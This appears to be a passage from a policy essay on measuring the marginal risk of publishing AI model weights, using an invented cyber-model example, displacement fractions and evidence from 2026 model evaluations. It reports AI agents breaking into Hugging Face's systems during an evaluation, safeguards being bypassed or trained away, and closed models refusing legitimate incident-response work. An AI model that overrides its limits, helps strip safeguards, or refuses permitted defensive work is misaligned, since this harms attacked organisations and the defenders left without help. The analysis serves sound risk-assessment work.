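Publication more than doubles the number of break-ins compared with a world without AI models, but increases it by only about 4 percent compared with today's models. It therefore looks dangerous in the first comparison and almost harmless in the second, although the model and the attackers are the same in both.

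A developer that used only the figure of 360 would greatly overestimate how many break-ins it could prevent by keeping the weights private, because most of them would happen anyway with models that are already public. The figure still helps show how dangerous this kind of capability is, and therefore how much effort to put into defending against it.

The comparison with today's models relies least on prediction, but it assumes that nothing will change for a year. Including expected models comes closest to showing what the developer's own decision would change, which is what the developer wants to know. But this comparison is also the easiest to abuse, because a developer that wants to publish can always predict that someone else will soon do the same. The forecast should therefore name the models and the dates, using evidence such as the measured lag of open-weight models behind the best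 closed ones. It should also include a case in which the rival model arrives late. If the rival took nine months instead of three, publishing would add 18 break-ins instead of six.

Available models also differ in how freely a criminal can use them. A rival's hosted model may be just as capable, but its developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, which makes it less useful to a criminal than a set of weights on the criminal's own computer. Suppose the figure of 48 break-ins a month had assumed hosted models had no safeguards, and the true figure was 30. Publishing would then add 240 break-ins over the year instead of 24. A developer should list the models in its comparison and note how an attacker would get each one, what it would cost and which safeguards would remain.

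### Marginal risk

A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond that of today's models and tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made the term common in AI policy. The paper examines how much open-weight models add to the risk of deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Kapoor and colleagues were concerned that a study could show a model giving dangerous advice without checking whether the same advice was easy to find with a web search.

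Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step assessment. For the cyber model, the developer would first identify the threat, such as criminals breaking into hospital networks. It would then describe how often this already happens and what defenses hospitals have. Next it would look for evidence that the new weights make the attacks easier or more common, and ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. Finally, it would state its assumptions and uncertainties. When they applied these steps to earlier research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk.

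The fourth step is the hardest, because the developer has to test what attackers could do with the model after modifying it. OpenAI tried this before it released its gpt-oss models in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-equipped attacker might. They then compared the modified model with open-weight models from other developers and with o3, a closed OpenAI model.

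The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged below its threshold for "High" capability in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The comparison with other open-weight models is the better guide to marginal risk, since attackers could download and modify those too. The comparison with o3 checks whether the model was too dangerous by OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI was assessing its own product, and a capability test does not measure how many attacks would follow, but the study shows that a developer can report both comparisons.

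Marginal risk now also affects what developers promise, since some safety frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them.

### When small additions accumulate

The main objection to marginal risk is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose developers may publish any model that raises the number of break-ins by no more than 5 percent. Fifteen releases in a row that each added the full 5 percent would all pass this test, but together they would raise break-ins from 48 a month to about 100, five times the figure for a world without AI models.

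A developer can even benefit from harm that its earlier models made possible, because that harm makes a new model appear to add less. In our example, the developer had published earlier models, and some of the 48 monthly break-ins may be due to them.

Simultaneous releases cause a related problem. Suppose two developers plan to publish models on the same day, and releasing either or both would raise break-ins from 48 to 50 a month. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release would change nothing, because the other model will be out anyway. But the two releases together add 24 break-ins a year, which the developers could prevent only by acting jointly.

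EPA has faced a version of this problem with chemical plants. Some companies wanted the agency to divide each plant's accident count by its number of processes, which would have made large plants look safer. EPA refused in 2017 because people who live next to a plant care how often it has an accident, not how often each process does. In 2024 it went further, taking account of people who live near several plants by imposing extra duties on plants within a mile of each other.

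The 2026 proposal would remove those duties. EPA does not dispute that communities near clusters of refineries and chemical plants have had more frequent accidents, but it says it knows of no evidence that one plant makes its neighbor more hazardous. Both can be true, because people living near several plants face their combined risk even if each plant adds only its own.

The objection does not make the marginal figure wrong, though it is right about what the figure leaves out. If the developer in our example keeps its weights private, it will prevent between six and 24 break-ins, however many earlier releases have made possible. Pretending that it could prevent 360 would not protect anyone, and could lead the developer to turn away legitimate users for very little benefit.

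The developer can instead report total risk, measured from a fixed date, alongside marginal risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes this approach for biological and chemical weapons. It rates a model's capability as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Later releases by other companies cannot shrink this measure because the baseline stays at 2021.

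A total is useful only if someone acts on it, and no single developer is responsible for the sum of everyone's releases. The developer needs the marginal figure to decide about its own weights. Governments and the organizations that attackers target need to know that break-ins have risen from 20 a month to 48, because they have to defend against all of them.

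## Finding where the activity goes and how much of it moves

The developer of the cyber model has decided to compare, over twelve months, publishing the weights with keeping them on its own servers. Next it has to work out what the people who would have downloaded the weights will do without them. Some will find another way to do the same thing, so the developer needs to know how many will and where they will do it.

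### Where the activity can go

| Destination | How the activity gets there | What an assessor could look at |
|---|---|---|
| Another closed developer | Customers open an account with a rival that still offers the capability | The rival's usage logs, which outsiders rarely see |
| An open-weight model | Users download the weights and run them | Download counts, which don't reveal what people do next |
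| An older or blocked version | Users keep a copy they already have, or get round the block | Files still in circulation, use of workaround tools |
| The developer's own staff | Employees go on using the withheld model | The developer's internal logs |
| None | Users give up or do the work without AI | Surveys, and little else |

Some people who wanted the cyber model's weights will settle for an account on the developer's own hosted service, so that service is also a destination.

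Internal use is easy to overlook, but a developer may still make heavy use of a model that the public cannot get. A developer that assumes an unreleased model can do no harm leaves out people whom internal use could put at risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI said that several of its models drove the attack, including "an even more capable pre-release model", as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI would have tested the model whatever it planned to release, so this was not displacement. Internal use counts as displaced only if restraint increases it, for example because staff take over computing capacity that customers would have used.

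Restraint can also stop useful work. Attackers and defenders need many of the same skills, so a developer that withholds a hacking capability from attackers also withholds it from people who want to fix security flaws. If a defender gives up, the activity has stopped but nobody is safer, so an assessor should record lost defense separately.

### The displacement fraction

Climate economists measure a similar problem. If one country taxes carbon, its steelmakers may cut production while steelmakers abroad expand to fill the orders. The rate of carbon leakage is the rise in emissions abroad that the policy causes, divided by the fall at home. If a tax cuts emissions at home by 100 tonnes and causes 20 extra tonnes abroad, the leakage rate is 20 percent, and global emissions fall by 80 tonnes.

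The displacement fraction, d, applies the same logic to restraint:

d = rise in the activity elsewhere because of the restraint ÷ fall in the activity at the restrained developer

We can calculate d for the earlier cyber model example if we add one assumption. If the developer publishes the weights, there will be 600 serious break-ins over the year, and we assume attackers would use the new weights in 200 of them. If the developer keeps the weights private and attackers have only today's models, there will be 576 break-ins. Break-ins using the new weights fall by 200, while break-ins by other means rise from 400 to 576, so d is 176 ÷ 200, or 0.88. If the developer keeps the weights private but a rival publishes an equally capable model after three months, the total is 594. Break-ins by other means then rise by 194, and d is 0.97.

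Both the rise and the fall are differences from the comparison case, not from the month before, because use of most AI models is growing anyway. Suppose a developer turns away 1,000 requests a week, and a rival's traffic then grows by 700. If the rival would have gained 300 without the restraint, only 400 of the requests moved, and d is 0.4 instead of 0.7.

The fraction can exceed 1 if people who switch to a free model use it more than they used the paid one. It can be negative if one developer's restraint also reduces the activity elsewhere.

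Carbon leakage is simpler in one respect, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted. Economists can therefore work out the effect on the climate directly from the leakage rate. An AI developer needs to know more than d to estimate harm, because the people who move may not be the ones who do harm, and the destination may be more or less dangerous than the model they left.

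An invented example shows how far the first of these can mislead. A hosted model has 1,000 users who ask it about software flaws, and 50 of them are criminals. When the developer blocks such questions, 40 of the criminals and 380 of the other 950 users switch to an open-weight model. Counting everyone, d is 0.42, and the developer might conclude that the block stopped more than half of the misuse. But d is 0.8 for the criminals alone, so the block stopped only a fifth of the misuse.

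No published study appears to have measured d for a developer's decision to withhold a model. The nearest evidence comes from a government ban, a filtered image generator, tests of possible substitutes and research on crime.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from April 1, 2023 until late April. Because the block was sudden and covered only one country, economists could compare Italians with their neighbors before and after it. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 people in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered.

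The figure refers only to the chance that a programmer who listed an employer or other organization would publish a software release on a given day. That chance averaged about 2.4 percent, and the ban cut it by 1.2 percentage points. The same programmers' total activity on GitHub did not measurably change, and neither did the number of releases by programmers who listed no organization.

A year later the two economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which added Spain, followed more than 36,000 users and measured output more broadly. It found no significant overall effect on output. The main estimate is a rise of about 3 percent, with a margin of error from a fall of 4 percent to a rise of 9 percent. Less experienced programmers became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days after the ban, possibly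 because they no longer had to fix ChatGPT's mistakes. However, Italians resolved fewer of the problems that people report in software projects. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the same ban, estimated an immediate fall in productivity of 8.7 percent.

None of these figures is an estimate of d, because none measures how much people used ChatGPT or anything else. Even a firm finding that output did not change would be consistent with either a high or a low d. Programmers might have switched to something just as good, in which case d was close to 1. Or ChatGPT might have contributed so little to their output that they could stop using it without producing less, in which case d could have been close to 0.

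The evidence on workarounds is more direct. The simplest way round the block was a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Google's 0-to-100 index of searches for VPNs was 52 points higher in Italy than Kreitmeir and Raschky expected without the ban. It averaged 21 points higher over the week. They also looked at Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. The number of Italians connecting through its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9 percent, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

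This confirms that some people looked for a way back to ChatGPT and probably found one, but not how many. The search index does not count people. The unlisted entry points to Tor are a specialist tool, so a 9 percent rise may amount to few people, and some of them may have wanted it for other reasons. Many employers also forbid both tools on their networks. The ban did not cover GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that uses OpenAI's technology, so programmers could still use it without breaking the rules.

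The Italian case is limited evidence about what happens when an AI developer restrains itself. A national block leaves the service running everywhere else, so users can still reach the same model through a VPN. If the developer withdraws the model worldwide, a VPN no longer helps, and users have to find a different product. The Italian ban was also too short to show whether people would have settled on one.

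### What users did after Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI's experience with image generators is closer to the cyber model case, because the company changed its own product. In August 2022 it released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model. The training data included a substantial amount of pornography, and anyone who downloaded the model could switch off the filter meant to block sexual images. People soon adapted it to make sexual images of real people without their consent (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Video Deepfake Abuse*).

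In November Stability AI released version 2.0, having rigorously filtered explicit pornography out of the training data, according to *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023). Chemical engineers would call this substitution, because the company replaced the hazardous ingredient. Users protested. Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, answered that nobody had explained why a model should include both sexual content and images of children, The Decoder reported. He added that users could restore the sexual content by training the model further themselves. Stability AI soon released version 2.1, for which it resumed training with a much more lenient filter.

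Kamachee and colleagues later searched for sexual content on Civitai, the most popular site for sharing adapted versions of such models. They got more than 179,000 hits for the 1.x versions of Stable Diffusion and 128 for the 2.x versions. They got more than 300,000 for SDXL, a later model from the same company.

The filtering therefore seems to have worked on the model itself. Hardly anyone put the content back, even though Mostaque had told them it was possible. They didn't need to, because version 1 already did what they wanted and Stability AI could not recall it. A developer that filters its second model after publishing an unfiltered first one should expect a high d, at least until the first model becomes obsolete.

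The hits do not prove that d was high. They are totals from a single search, so they cannot show whether anyone switched between versions. Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, the part that interprets a user's prompt, and users complained that prompts naming certain artists no longer worked as before. People may therefore have avoided version 2.0 for every purpose, not just for sexual images. Hits for other kinds of content would help to test this. The hits also include legal images of adults or invented characters, so they are at best a proxy for abuse.

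How much moves also depends on how many suitable destinations exist. Kamachee and colleagues compared ten popular families of open-weight video generators. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 62 percent of the search hits on Civitai and an archive of it for models that make sexual videos, and for 94 percent of the sexual videos on Civitai that they could trace to one of the ten families. If users favor one model this heavily, d for a closed video generator could depend largely on what a single other company publishes.

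### Copies that look like moves

Immediately after Civitai tightened its content rules on April 23, 2025, harmful image models spread quickly to CivArchive, a less moderated site. *Monet* (2026), a survey of models built for harmful services on seven sites, calls this a rapid migration. Yet users created almost as many new models of this kind on Civitai in May (446) as in April (451).

An assessor who put model files into the formula would divide a large rise on CivArchive by a fall of five and get an absurdly high d, because the same file can be in two places at once. Carbon leakage doesn't have this problem, since a tonne of steel made abroad usually replaces a tonne made at home.

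In May Civitai also announced a ban on models designed to recreate real people, under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then organized to save the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, so one site's ban did not make them unavailable. But the activity that hurts people is making and sharing images, and the number of uploaded models does not measure how many images people made. Most of the copies might have gone unused, or a few might have become very popular. To estimate d, an assessor would need the number of images people made with these models before and after the ban, on both sites and on their own computers.

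### Mythos Preview and its possible substitutes

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic gave access only to a fixed group of companies, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

The original arrangement lasted about two months. On June 9 Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards that handed risky requests to an older model. Three days later Amazon told the White House about a way to bypass the safeguards. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts that the government imposed export controls and Anthropic withdrew both models. Fable was available again by July, when Hugging Face tried to use it.

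The Stimson Center, a policy institute in Washington, accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right but argues that it cannot work for long. It cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. It also warns that countries worried about losing access to American models may turn to Chinese ones. If this is right, d would start low, while nothing comparable exists, and rise toward 1 as other developers catch up.

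How fast it climbs depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested models on cyber tasks and found that the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. The gap in AISI's 2025 tests was six to ten months. But AISI cautions that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jump in capability with Mythos Preview.

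Two security companies tested whether the substitutes were already good enough, and got very different results. The first, AISLE, sells an AI system for finding software flaws. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how AISLE took flaws that Anthropic had publicized, isolated the relevant code and showed it to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight spotted a serious flaw in one operating system, but only one fully explained a subtler flaw in another.

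A reader then objected that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired code. AISLE tested six of the models on the repaired version, three times each. One answered correctly every time, and three raised a false alarm every time. A model that raises such false alarms can find a flaw if someone already knows where to look, but across a large program it would overwhelm its user with them.

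Semgrep, a rival seller of code-scanning tools, made the task harder in *Needles and haystacks* (2026) by giving five models the whole file instead of the relevant piece. Three were leading closed models, and two, from DeepSeek and Qwen, were what Semgrep called open-source contenders. Each model had eight attempts at each of two flaws, and none of the 80 attempts identified either flaw fully and correctly. The models did much better when Semgrep narrowed the search to a single function, as AISLE had.

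The results are compatible because finding a flaw in a large program is a different task from recognizing it in a few lines of code, and AISLE acknowledged that it had tested only the second. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company with access to Mythos Preview, similarly saw other leading models find a fair number of the same bugs but stop before combining them into a working attack.

An assessor therefore needs to estimate d separately for each task. A criminal who only needs help understanding a flaw could switch to an open-weight model and lose little, but one who wants a model to find the flaw and build the attack had no equal substitute in these tests. Both companies used models available in April 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since.

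Even a perfect test of whether substitutes can do a task would only partly determine d. If no available substitute can do the task, d for that task must be close to zero. If one can, d could have any value, because the test shows what people could do, not what they did. Usage data could not settle the question for Mythos Preview either. The public had never had access to the model, so there was no drop in its use to observe, and Anthropic could only have forecast how many attackers would have used it.

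### When the people refused are defenders

The best first-hand account of users moving to an open-weight model comes from defenders. After the July break-in, Hugging Face had to reconstruct an attack of more than 17,000 separate actions, a figure reported by SC Media. It first tried leading closed models, sending them large amounts of the attacker's real commands and code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Fortune identified the models that refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

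Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. It says AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days. The switch also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials it referred to, inside the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need one.

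A second account is much weaker. In July, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, publicized a developer's claim that the open-weight model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that this is one user's claim, not the result of a recognized test.

For Hugging Face's investigation, d was close to 1 because the work moved and got done, which was a good outcome. A low d is good when attackers lose access, because attacks stop, but bad when defenders lose access, because repairs and investigations stop. Suppose a restriction affects 100 attacks and 100 investigations, with a d of 0.9 for the attackers and 0.5 for the defenders. It prevents 10 attacks and 50 investigations, a difference that a single average of 0.7 would hide.

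Hugging Face is also a very unusual defender. Its business is hosting open-weight models, so it had the staff and the computers to switch models in the middle of an emergency. A small hospital with the same problem might have gone without a model. Even Hugging Face lost some time to the blocks, although it does not say how much.

### Why crime often does not move

Criminologists have studied displacement for much longer than AI researchers have. Situational crime prevention makes a particular crime harder to commit, for instance with better locks or street lighting. Critics often argue that offenders will go somewhere else.

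Preventing crime in one place often doesn't move it elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention measures, which contained 574 observations of whether crime had shifted. They found displacement in 26 percent of the observations. In 27 percent, crime also fell where the measure did not apply, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare the gains with the losses, when crime did move, the amount that moved tended to be smaller than the amount prevented.

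It would be a mistake to read the 26 percent as a d of 0.26. It is the share of observations in which any displacement appeared, so a measure that moved two burglaries counts the same as one that moved two hundred. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and recommends using the shares only as a general guide. The finding from the thirteen studies is closer to what an AI developer needs, because it suggests that d was usually below 1. (Criminologists also have a displacement quotient, which compares the size of the two changes.)

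In a later review of policing, *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) similarly found that displacement was far from inevitable and that diffusion of benefits seemed more likely. Crime also fell in the surrounding areas in most of the cases they examined, though they could not test that part of the evidence statistically.

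One likely reason is that many crimes depend on a convenient opportunity. A thief who finds a familiar car park well guarded has to find another, learn its routines and accept a new risk. He may decide it isn't worth the effort. Casual misuse of AI may work the same way. Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles reduce the number of abusive images, even though determined people can get past them, because making each step harder puts some people off.

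But a displaced AI user can switch much more easily than a displaced thief, because the user may only need to download another model and doesn't have to travel. Online communities also publish instructions and ready-made tools, so one skilled person can remove an obstacle for thousands of others. These differences would increase d.

The crime studies may also miss some displacement, because an evaluator who checks the neighboring streets will not notice a burglar who moves to another city or takes up fraud. AI has no equivalent nearby area to check, so an assessor who watches only the two or three most obvious substitutes could miss even more.

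AI restrictions could also produce a diffusion of benefits. Someone refused by one model might assume that others will refuse too, or rival developers might copy the restriction. Without evidence that either happens, a developer should not count on a negative d, but the crime research does justify rejecting the assumption that d is always 1.

### An estimate for the cyber model

The developer can now replace its single figure for d with a rough range for each kind of attacker. Suppose skilled criminal groups would commit 160 of the 200 break-ins that would use the new weights, and casual offenders the other 40. These figures are invented, but they match the earlier totals. The skilled groups already run open-weight models and can make up for a weaker one with their own expertise, so nearly all their activity would continue. Casual offenders depend more on the model, and the crime research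 suggests that some of them would give up.

| | Break-ins with the new weights | Assumed d | Still happen by other means | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled groups | 160 | 0.95 to 1 | 152 to 160 | 0 to 8 |
| Casual offenders | 40 | 0.6 to 0.85 | 24 to 34 | 6 to 16 |
| Total | 200 | 0.88 to 0.97 | 176 to 194 | 6 to 24 |

Casual offenders would commit a fifth of these break-ins, but at the midpoint of each range they account for 11 of the 15 that the developer would prevent. Most of the public evidence concerns the other group, since tests like AISLE's and Semgrep's measure what a capable user could get out of a substitute. The developer would learn more by measuring how often an ordinary person gives up after a refusal. It could get some of that evidence from its own hosted service, where it can see how many accounts stop asking but not whether their owners have started asking another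 model.

The developer needs a separate estimate for defenders. Most could use the hosted service if its safeguards let them work, but security researchers with confidential code could not. The developer could ask these researchers whether they would find another open-weight model or do without one.

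## Comparing the danger at the destination

An attack that moves to another model may do more or less damage there. The displacement fraction misses this, because it counts a request to a closely watched hosted model the same as a request to a model on a criminal's own computer. The relative harm rate, r, makes the correction:

r = expected harm per unit of activity at the destination ÷ expected harm per unit at the restrained developer

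Harm at the restrained developer means the harm its model would have done without the restraint. If r is 2, each displaced request does twice as much harm on average at its destination as it would have done at the restrained developer. If r is 0.5, it does half as much.

### What r depends on

The value of r depends on how capable the model at the destination is, how well its safeguards work, whether anyone monitors its use, and whether its developer can undo a mistake. To see how the first three combine, suppose criminals send 1,000 requests for help with break-ins to each of three models: a new model with published weights, the same model offered only as a hosted service, and an older open-weight model.

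| Out of 1,000 malicious requests | New model, weights published | New model, hosted | Older open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the model fulfills | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Left after the developer closes suspicious accounts | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the help leads to a break-in | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Break-ins | 200 | 10 | 50 |

Suppose the developer already runs the hosted service and starts blocking all questions about hacking. Criminals who switch to the older open-weight model go from 10 break-ins per 1,000 requests to 50, so r is 5. The rate rises because they get 20 times as much help from the older model, though that help is a quarter as likely to work.

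For a developer deciding whether to publish the new weights, r for the same destination is 0.25, because the published model would have had no working safeguards either. For criminals who settle for the hosted service, r is only 0.05. So r depends both on the destination and on what the developer would have done instead of holding back.

These numbers last longer when the developer can't undo a mistake. The host can repair a faulty filter or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people can go on using the old one, as they did with Stable Diffusion.

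The assessor also has to use the same unit for r as for d. The table counts requests, so r includes the older model's lower success rate. The earlier estimates of d for the cyber model counted break-ins, which already left out attempts that fail because the substitute is weaker. With break-ins as the unit, r should cover only the damage each one does, or the assessor would count the same failures twice.

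### Weak safeguards that nobody can repair

Open-weight models are the main reason r can exceed 1. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that developers cannot recall published weights and that users can bypass or train away the safeguards. People who train a model further for a harmless purpose can also weaken its safeguards accidentally, and standard tests often miss the change. A license can forbid misuse, but the developer has little power to enforce it.

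The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, with the model's safeguards intact. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when the testers added published tricks for getting round refusals. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building attacks on known software flaws without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese models.

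CAISI regards these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it left the built-in refusals in place and anyone who runs the model can remove them.

CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, got a similar result with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They tested it in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In AISI's separate tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, safeguards were barely an obstacle either.

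Z.ai can see requests to its hosted version of GLM-5.2, but not what people do with the model on their own computers. A criminal who uses the hosted version for convenience may therefore face some of the same checks as at an American company. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and cautions that hosted versions might give different results, especially on safeguards.

When CAISI tested the leading American models, it used versions without the public product's filters. Its official scores are a fair measure of capability, but an ordinary customer would get less help from the filtered product than the unfiltered versions can give. An assessor who used these scores to measure the danger of the hosted service would overstate the harm at the restrained developer and so underestimate r.

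### How far behind the open-weight models are

The destination is often less capable, which lowers r below 1. Researchers usually express the difference in capability as a lag, the age of the closed models that the best open-weight models can match.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four months on average. It compared them using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. It then averaged the gaps.

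The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch re-estimated the scores from many random resamples of the benchmark results and used a generous test, treating an open-weight model as level if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the resamples. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

Epoch thinks even this may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The index also leaves out unreleased closed models. This omission matters most when an assessor is evaluating a decision to keep a leading model private.

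AISI measured cyber skills directly, basing its July 2026 estimate of four to seven months on two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems for someone with a general technical background to problems for experts. In the second, models had to attack simulated computer networks from start to finish. The main network required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

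On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On the main simulated network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that network than a closed model released seven months before it, which was not among the best at cyberattacks even when new. DeepSeek therefore probably lagged by more than seven months on long attacks.

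AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it had only a few of them. The networks also had no defenders, security software or penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-run company. On the other hand, AISI did not tune the open-weight models for the tests, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they are.

Other estimates vary with the model and the skill.

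| Measured by | Open-weight model | Skill | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | General | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 on short tasks, nearly 7 on networks |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 5 on short tasks, at least 7 on networks |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |

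CAISI had also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the US frontier overall (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The latest cyber estimate is from October, when Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied an Epoch index of cyber skills to Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3.

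A lag in months does not convert directly into r. In the joint test of Kimi K3, models had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. But K3 achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models achieved it in an average of 20. So r could be close to zero for an attacker who needs that outcome and close to 1 for one who needs only the early steps.

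K3 did better on AISI's simulated network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it reached the end in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. They call the results preliminary, and their overall cyber score for K3 is based on a single benchmark.

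A low price can offset some of a model's weakness. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a criminal could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with a closed model. If r is measured per attempt, it doesn't include the extra attempts. They belong in d, which can therefore exceed 1.

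### A lag is also time

While open-weight models lag behind closed ones, defenders can use the better closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have comparable help. AISI calls this lag a preparation time. Publishing a leading model's weights would end it immediately, so a developer that keeps its weights private preserves the preparation time, even if a rival eventually catches up.

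The lag also makes r change during the assessment. For the developer that decides not to publish its new weights, r is 0.25 while only the older open-weight model is available. If a rival publishes an equally capable model after three months, r rises to 1 for the remaining nine. If requests arrive at a steady rate, r then averages 0.81 over the year, compared with 0.44 if the rival takes nine months.

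The published estimates may not accurately predict when open-weight models will match the developer's current model, because they measure how long open-weight models took to match earlier closed models.

How much the time helps depends on what defenders do with it. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, thinks this is overstated. He told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). If he is right, a few months may protect large software companies much more than the hospitals that use their products.

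Mozilla publishes the code for security fixes to its Firefox browser before users receive the fixed version. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who waits for the defender to reveal a flaw may not need the best model, so a lag of six or seven months may give little protection against this kind of attack.

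### What has happened to OpenAI's baseline

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss, described earlier, is the clearest attempt by a developer to measure how much danger its model would add to that of existing open-weight models. The modified gpt-oss barely outperformed its open-weight competitors, so attackers without access to it would have lost little by using one of them instead. The capability part of r was therefore close to 1.

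OpenAI trained the model for harm before testing it. But in the official tests of Chinese models, AISI made no special effort to bring out the models' abilities, and CAISI did not test any with their refusals removed. An attacker might both bring out a model's abilities and remove its refusals, so those tests may understate the danger at the destination.

The comparison in OpenAI's study is out of date, though, because stronger open-weight models have since been released. On the Epoch AI index, the larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025, scores 145.6, and two later versions score 148.2 (January 2026) and 151.6 (April 2026). The best open-weight score has therefore risen nearly 11 points above gpt-oss in less than nine months. That is more than the 8-point gap between open and closed models in Epoch's May estimate.

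Withholding gpt-oss today would protect almost nobody, since people can download much better models. But a developer that repeated the study now could publish a model much more dangerous than gpt-oss and truthfully report that it added little to the danger from models people can already download. OpenAI partly guarded against this by also comparing gpt-oss with its own closed model o3, which does not change when competitors release new models.

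Even that comparison is less reassuring now, because both later Kimi models score above o3's 147.3 on the Epoch index, although the margins of error overlap. The index measures general ability, so it doesn't show whether a modified Kimi would beat o3 at biology or hacking. But it suggests that the models attackers can get are no longer weaker than o3.

### Is the restrained developer the careful one?

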